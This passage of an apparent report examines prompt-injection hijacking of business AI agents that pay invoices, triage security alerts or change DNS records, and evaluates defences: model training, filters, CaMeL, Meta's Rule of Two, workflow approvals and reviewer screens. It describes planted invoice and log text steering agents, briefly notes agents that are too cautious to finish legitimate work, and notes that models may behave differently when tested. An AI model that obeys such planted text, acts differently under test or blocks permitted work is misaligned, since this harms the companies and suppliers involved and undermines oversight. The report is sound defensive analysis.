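SailPoint also reports that 23% of respondents said somebody had tricked their agents into revealing access credentials. That is about 65 to 80 organisations in a modest sample, depending on whether the share refers to all respondents or only to those with agents. If the sample were representative, there would have been thousands of such incidents by mid-2025, but the public record contains hardly any.

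Incidents must go unrecorded partly because companies don't report them, and often don't notice them, since a hijacked agent's log entries look routine. When a company discovers a payment to a false supplier, its finance department will probably record it as invoice fraud, whether a clerk or an agent approved it. Data protection laws generally require companies to report leaks of personal data, but may not cover a bad purchase or a wrongly closed alert. A company that has lost money this way also has good reasons to keep quiet, because publicity would embarrass it and other attackers would learn that its agent can be fooled.

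The survey figures may also be too high. "Tricked" could cover an employee who got a chatbot to display a password during a test. Respondents answer from memory, nobody checks their answers, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to fill in the questionnaire. The company that pays for the survey usually sells the remedy, and it can get a high figure without dishonesty by asking a broad question and putting the most alarming answer in the press release.

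The available evidence can't establish how many hijackings have occurred. If attacks were common and companies hid them, there would probably still be more cases like Cline's, where the damage reached outsiders who had no reason to stay silent. The scarcity of such cases is some evidence that serious hijackings with visible effects were rare up to early 2026, but it doesn't show whether small fraudulent payments were rare, because outsiders never see those. A company can improve its own count by recording what its agents read before each payment or system change, and by checking that record whenever it investigates an ordinary fraud.

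## What tests of the defences show

A company can't estimate from the incident record how many attacks to expect, so it has to choose its defences largely on how they perform in tests. A defence can act on the model, the software around the model or the company's workflow, or it can rely on a person to sign off the result. Most of the advice to companies concerns workflows and reviewers, but researchers have tested these far less thoroughly than models.

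### Training the model

Developers train a model on examples of planted commands until it learns to ignore them and continue its task. The company using the model doesn't need to install anything, and the model does ordinary work almost as well as before, as long as the planted commands look out of place.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports figures that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The failure rates are about 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect injection is a few hundred times as likely to work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect injection score is the relevant one for an agent that reads invoices or firewall logs.

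A single percentage is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, also give results for repeated attempts. The table combines VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 with those that Digital Applied (2026) took from the card for Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
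|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with added safeguards | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

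The attacker's success rate against the screen-operating agent rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight. The agent must have failed early in some scenarios and resisted almost every attempt in others, and in about a fifth it resisted all 200. A company can't tell from an average over scenarios which group its own set-up resembles.

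The coding rows don't form a trend either. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in February and its successor Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%, probably because the test became harder rather than because the model became worse. The improvement from 2.09% to 0.41% is easier to trust because both figures come from the same comparison. The 0.41% would be an excellent result if it is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, but if it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, it would mean an average of 0.8 successes per scenario over 200 attempts.

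Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, a model closely related to Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. An outside benchmark is useful because the developer didn't choose the attacks. These figures now describe older versions. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. Coding is the only setting in the table that resembles any of the four kinds of company work, and it resembles only part of one, change management.

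### Filtering what goes in

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that inspects text before the agent reads it and blocks or marks whatever looks like an injection. The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate recommend filters in their guidance but say that controls on input "can partially mitigate" the common risks. The safeguards in the table were also only partly effective, removing about a quarter of the successful attacks on Opus 4.6 and leaving more than half of the scenarios open to a persistent attacker.

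Many filters have proved less effective in adaptive tests, where the attack is tailored to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and most did far worse than their developers had reported.

A filter costs little to run, but every false alarm delays a genuine message. That delay is tolerable in a finance inbox, where somebody can check a held invoice an hour later. In a SOC, suspicious text is often the evidence, so it would be better for the filter to mark the text and leave the original where an analyst can read it. Plausible lies remain a problem in both settings. The detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested could barely tell a false claim of authority from an ordinary email, and a stricter threshold would mostly block more emails from honest suppliers.

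### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

A company can also design the software so that outside text cannot determine the agent's actions, whether or not anyone recognises the text as an attack. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and the account number, make the payment.
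2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a value from the invoice, it passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and it has to return its answer in the form the program asked for, such as a number.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it. A value calculated from labelled values inherits their labels.
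5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy that the company has written. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter refuses it or asks the employee.

Text in the invoice can't add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the invoice. This is a much stronger defence than training a model to ignore such text. It also attaches authority to each item instead of to the whole program, as Hardy preferred.

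The invoice can still supply a false account number, unless the policy in step 5 allows payments only to accounts in the approved vendor file. CaMeL's design itself protects the choice of actions, but protection of the payee depends on how well the company has written that policy.

In the simulated workplace AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its models read and wrote nearly three times as much text, which raises the running cost by about the same factor. The guarantee doesn't cover false statements in a summary, since these involve no forbidden tool call.

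The design reduces performance much more when the agent can't plan ahead. Foerster and colleagues (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their planner writes a complete plan before it sees the screen, with branches for the situations it expects. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading undefended models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Foerster and colleagues also found that the design stops planted instructions but needs further measures to stop outside content from influencing which branch the agent takes.

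These two results suggest that a plan fixed in advance suits invoice payment better than security investigations. Paying an invoice takes the same steps almost every time, so a fixed plan loses little. Investigating a security alert is closer to the screen-operating case, because what an analyst should search for next depends on the last result. If a SOC fixed the whole plan in advance, its agent would probably be safe but miss things.

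### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for deciding how much an agent may do without supervision. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes input that the company can't trust;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

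An invoice agent that pays suppliers has all three properties. So did the agent in the Cloudflare demonstration, which read strangers' web requests, had access to the company's settings and could change its DNS records. The rule would require approval for both, and an engineer could work that out in a few minutes from a list of each agent's tools. Applying the rule doesn't require special software or predicting what an attacker will write, so it is more practical than CaMeL for a company that buys its agents ready-made.

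Splitting the work between agents is an obvious way to comply, but it is easy to do badly. For example, one agent reads the invoice and a second, which never reads outside text directly, makes the payment. If the first agent sends a free-text recommendation, the outside text can still reach the second agent through it, as happened when Sentry's own agent passed a false remedy to a coding agent. The split helps if the second agent receives only an invoice number and looks up the rest itself.

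An agent with only two of the properties can also cause harm. For example, an agent that reads logs and has access to sensitive systems, but can't change anything, may give an analyst a false summary. Meta supports the rule with worked examples rather than measurements, and no published 2026 experiment appears to have compared companies' agents with and without it. The best support for the rule is indirect and comes from *LogJack*, where most models ran almost no planted commands when told only to report.

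### Separating evidence from inference in a SOC

Security teams have begun to build their own agent systems with a similar division. According to Luft (2026), in *The teams building their own agentic SOC already wrote the spec*, teams at Databricks, Salesforce, WRITER, Box and Coinbase published accounts of such systems within eight months and arrived at the same architecture without coordinating. Luft co-founded LimaCharlie, which sells tools for this work. Agreement among five capable teams is a good reason to look at the design, but they could all have missed the same weakness, and their accounts of building the systems are not tests against an attacker.

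*Building an evidence-grounded agentic security operations harness on Cloudflare*, published by Cloudflare in October 2026, describes a design whose central idea is to separate evidence collection from model inference. In a design like this, conventional software can run the searches and store the results, and the model reasons over a record that it did not select and cannot edit.

If fixed code always runs the same basic searches for a given type of alert, a badly chosen query can do less damage. That would address the weakness Tsegai and colleagues found in agents that dismissed real attacks after an empty search. A reviewer can also compare the model's conclusion with the stored evidence, and a later investigator can see exactly what evidence the model had.

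Even with this separation, the model still has to read log entries written by an attacker. Fixed searches are also less flexible, so the model needs some way to request more data, and outside text could influence the investigation through those requests. The value of the design therefore depends on what happens after the model reaches a conclusion. Sending the conclusion to an analyst with its evidence attached is much less dangerous than letting it close an alert automatically.

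Cloudflare has applied the same caution to changes made by a service it announced in September. The service finds vulnerabilities and writes code fixes, but needs human approval to deploy protections against active threats (Mboizi, 2026, *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight*).

### A payment with workflow controls

Workflow controls change what the company's other systems will accept from the agent, without changing the agent itself. Five controls, all familiar from accounting and system administration, work together: the agent may propose an action but not approve it, each approval covers one exact operation, the system checks permissions again when the action is carried out, proposing and executing require separate identities, and the company can undo the result.

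Take an invoice for £12,400 from an existing supplier, which mentions a new bank account.

1. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment. Its account can create proposals and nothing else. The proposal contains the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount, but has no field for a bank account.
2. The payment system takes the account from the vendor file, which the agent can't edit, and matches the invoice with the order and the warehouse's delivery record.
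3. An employee approves the payment. The system ties the approval to the supplier, the account, the amount, the currency and the invoice number, and lets it expire at the end of the day. The approval works once.
4. A separate payment service, with its own identity and keys, executes the approved payment. Immediately before it does so, it checks that the employee still has authority over this budget, that nobody has changed the supplier's account since the approval and that the invoice is still unpaid.
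5. The system holds the money for a day if this is the first payment to an account.

The sentence about the new bank account has no effect on this payment, whether or not the agent treated it as true. If the supplier really has changed banks, the money goes to the old account or bounces, and someone has to sort that out. Changing the vendor file needs a separate process, in which an employee calls the supplier on a number the company already had. This design will inconvenience honest suppliers more often than fraudulent ones.

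The last step delays the payment rather than reversing it, because a bank transfer is hard to get back. Making payments reversible mostly means holding the money until the company has had time to notice a mistake.

If planted text led the agent to order goods that nobody needed, and the goods arrived, the controls would not catch the invoice, because it would match both the order and the delivery record. To prevent this, the company needs to apply the same five controls to the purchase order, checking it against an employee's request.

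### A DNS change with the same controls

An agent that reviews requests blocked by the firewall might conclude that the company should point its website's DNS record to a new address. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent could make that change itself.

With the controls in place, the agent has a read-only key and files a proposal that names the DNS record and gives its current and proposed values. A deployment service holds the only key that can write to DNS. The approval names both values, so it lapses if somebody else edits the record in the meantime. Before it writes, the service checks that the approver is still responsible for this domain and that there is an open change request written by someone other than the agent. It then saves the old record so an engineer can restore it with one command.

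A DNS change is easier to undo than a payment, but the reversal doesn't take effect instantly. Other computers store DNS answers for a period set in the record. If that period is an hour, some visitors could go to the wrong server for up to an hour after the engineer has restored the record. Passwords or emails that reached the wrong server in that time can't be recalled. The approval should therefore cover the storage period as well as the address, and an automatic test of the website immediately after each change would limit the damage.

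The payment is easier to verify than the DNS change because the company has an order and a delivery record that predate the invoice. The only independent record of the DNS change may be a change request that another employee wrote because of the same misleading logs, and an urgent security change may have no request at all. A company could let the agent make a few reversible emergency changes by itself, such as blocking one address for an hour, and require approval for anything that redirects traffic. Blocking can also do harm. In Nguyen's test, a system cut off its own gateway, so the changes allowed without approval should exclude blocking the company's own machines.

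The agencies recommend most of these controls. They want a central check of identity and authorisation for every request, credentials issued only when a high-impact action needs them, and cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. They also advise running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a human reviews it, which would have stopped the patching agent in their example.

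Tests of these controls are scarce and mostly show why the controls are needed. Shi and Mou found that approvals could authorise operations nobody had considered, but their evidence comes from only three document tasks. *SudoBench* also suggests that blocking unauthorised calls won't fix an agent that is too cautious to finish legitimate work. Strict controls may even hide this problem, because a payment the agent failed to make looks much like one the system rightly blocked.

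### What a reviewer has to see

Nearly all the advice ends by recommending human sign-off. Sign-off is only useful if the reviewer can disagree with the agent, and to do that the reviewer needs information that the agent did not write.

For the payment, the reviewer should see the supplier's name and account from the vendor file, the date they were last changed and the name of the employee who changed them. The order, delivery record and original invoice should be one click away. For the DNS change, the reviewer needs the current and proposed values from the DNS provider, the owner of the new address and the change request with its author. In both cases, the screen should also list the outside documents the agent read before making the proposal. The agent's explanation can appear below the records, labelled as such.

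A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can do little more than put their name to the decision. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text corrupted most of the summaries that an undefended model wrote, and a reviewer who read nothing else would have had no reason to object.

Canale's simulated SOC provides the best measurement of what human review adds. A human who reviewed every alert contained 15 more attacks than automatic containment did, but took about 20 minutes longer. However, the reviewers in a simulation don't get tired, and human review is limited mainly by attention.

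Approval fatigue is the tendency, after many harmless requests, to approve new ones without looking. Older research on phones gives some idea of how little attention people pay to permission screens. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. These were consumers who wanted to use the app, not employees responsible for a budget.

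Data on agents comes mainly from coding. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of the permission requests they receive. This kind of figure does not prove fatigue, although many people cite it as proof, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were fine. Comparing new and experienced users is more informative. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

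So these users switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, rather than simply ceasing to pay attention. That can be sensible for a programming task that lasts an hour and leaves a draft to inspect, but it doesn't work for a payment or a DNS change, which is over in a second, before anyone can interrupt.

Asking people for approval less often is the most promising remedy. Anthropic found in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach, cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. Finance departments can similarly send reviewers only payments that involve new accounts, changed accounts or unusually large amounts. If a company pays 300 invoices a day and a proper review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes ten hours, and nobody will do it properly for long. Reviewing only the selected payments,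 perhaps 15 a day, takes half an hour.

The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a reviewer, based on each action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, similarly argues that the threshold for review should depend on how much damage an action could do, not on how confident the model sounds. This principle is right for hijacking in particular, because an agent that has accepted a false claim may be entirely confident.

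### Low-risk tasks only, or layered controls?

The agencies, from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, starting with clearly defined ones, and to extend an agent's access and autonomy in stages. Until practices and standards mature, they say organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, because the company may be able to simplify or eliminate it.

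Their evidence is mostly about uncertainty. They argue that the results of existing evaluations change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They add that models may behave differently during tests. They offer no count of incidents or losses. Their argument is better supported by the laboratory studies and product demonstrations, in which agents with ordinary permissions repeatedly carried out strangers' instructions, than by their own invented examples.

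The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in August 2025, writing that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If "secure" means guaranteed to resist attack, this probably still holds for agents that decide freely what to do with outside text. CaMeL offers a guarantee for a narrower kind of agent, and the models have improved since Schneier wrote.

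Others accept that the model will sometimes fail and think companies can design workflows that withstand its failures. RK writes, "The model is rarely the weak point. The workflow is." On this view, a company should treat an agent like any other new service that can write to important systems, by giving it narrow permissions, testing it where mistakes do little harm, requiring approval for serious actions and logging what it read. RK writes that organisations which scale AI successfully tend to work this way, but gives no data on how many do or how their agents fared under attack.

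The practical case for wider use of agents rests on limited evidence. Attack success rates have fallen in some settings, but those settings did not include finance or DNS work. CaMeL kept most of an agent's usefulness in AgentDojo, which is a simulation. Companies already run agents at scale without a long public list of losses, though many losses could go unnoticed or unreported. The security teams' build reports also don't compare a layered system with a simpler one under the same attacks.

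Some of the disagreement is about what counts as the agent's task. The agencies would surely call paying suppliers high-risk. But an agent that can only fill in a proposal, which a separate system then checks against records the agent can't change, is much less dangerous than one that releases money. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a human for high-stakes ones, which suggests they expect some use of agents for such work. A company could follow both sides' advice by giving an agent only a low-risk part of a high-risk process.

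The agencies still differ from RK in wanting a company to wait until it has good evidence that its controls work. RK would add the controls, widen the agent's access gradually and learn from the logs. RK's approach suits actions that a company can undo and mistakes that it will notice, but not payments to new accounts, because a company may learn of a false payment only when the real supplier complains months later.

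### Recommended controls that nobody has tested on this work

Several controls that the agencies or security companies recommend appear to have no published test on company payments, purchases or DNS changes. The table lists each control with the closest available result.

| Recommended control | Nearest test | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Approval tied to the exact operation | Shi and Mou's three document tasks | How many false payments it stops, and how many honest ones it delays |
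| Fresh permission check for every request | Siu and colleagues' calculation for a simulated firm | How it performs when the agent is allowed to do what the attacker wants |
| Approval by several agents | Zanolini's payment checkers | Whether agents in a working finance system have records independent enough to disagree |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Canale's simulated SOC | How real reviewers perform after weeks of harmless requests |
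| Comparison of the agent's current goal with an approved one | None on these workflows | Whether it notices an agent that still has the right goal but believes a false record |
| Rollback | None on these workflows | How much a company loses before it notices and reverses a change |

Two of these defences look weaker than the agencies believe. Comparing goals can catch an agent that has abandoned its task, but the agents that merged harmful code in Choi and colleagues' experiment were still pursuing their assigned goal of merging only safe code. Approval by several agents adds little protection if they all read the same forged document, as Zanolini's checkers did.

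Most of the missing tests would be inexpensive. A finance department could run the paired test suggested earlier for procurement agents on copies of last year's invoices, with its controls switched on and no money leaving the company. It could also time the reviewers. To measure fatigue, it would have to slip a few altered invoices into the reviewers' ordinary work over several months, with management's consent and the transfers blocked. Banks and email security teams already test their staff in a similar way with fake phishing messages.
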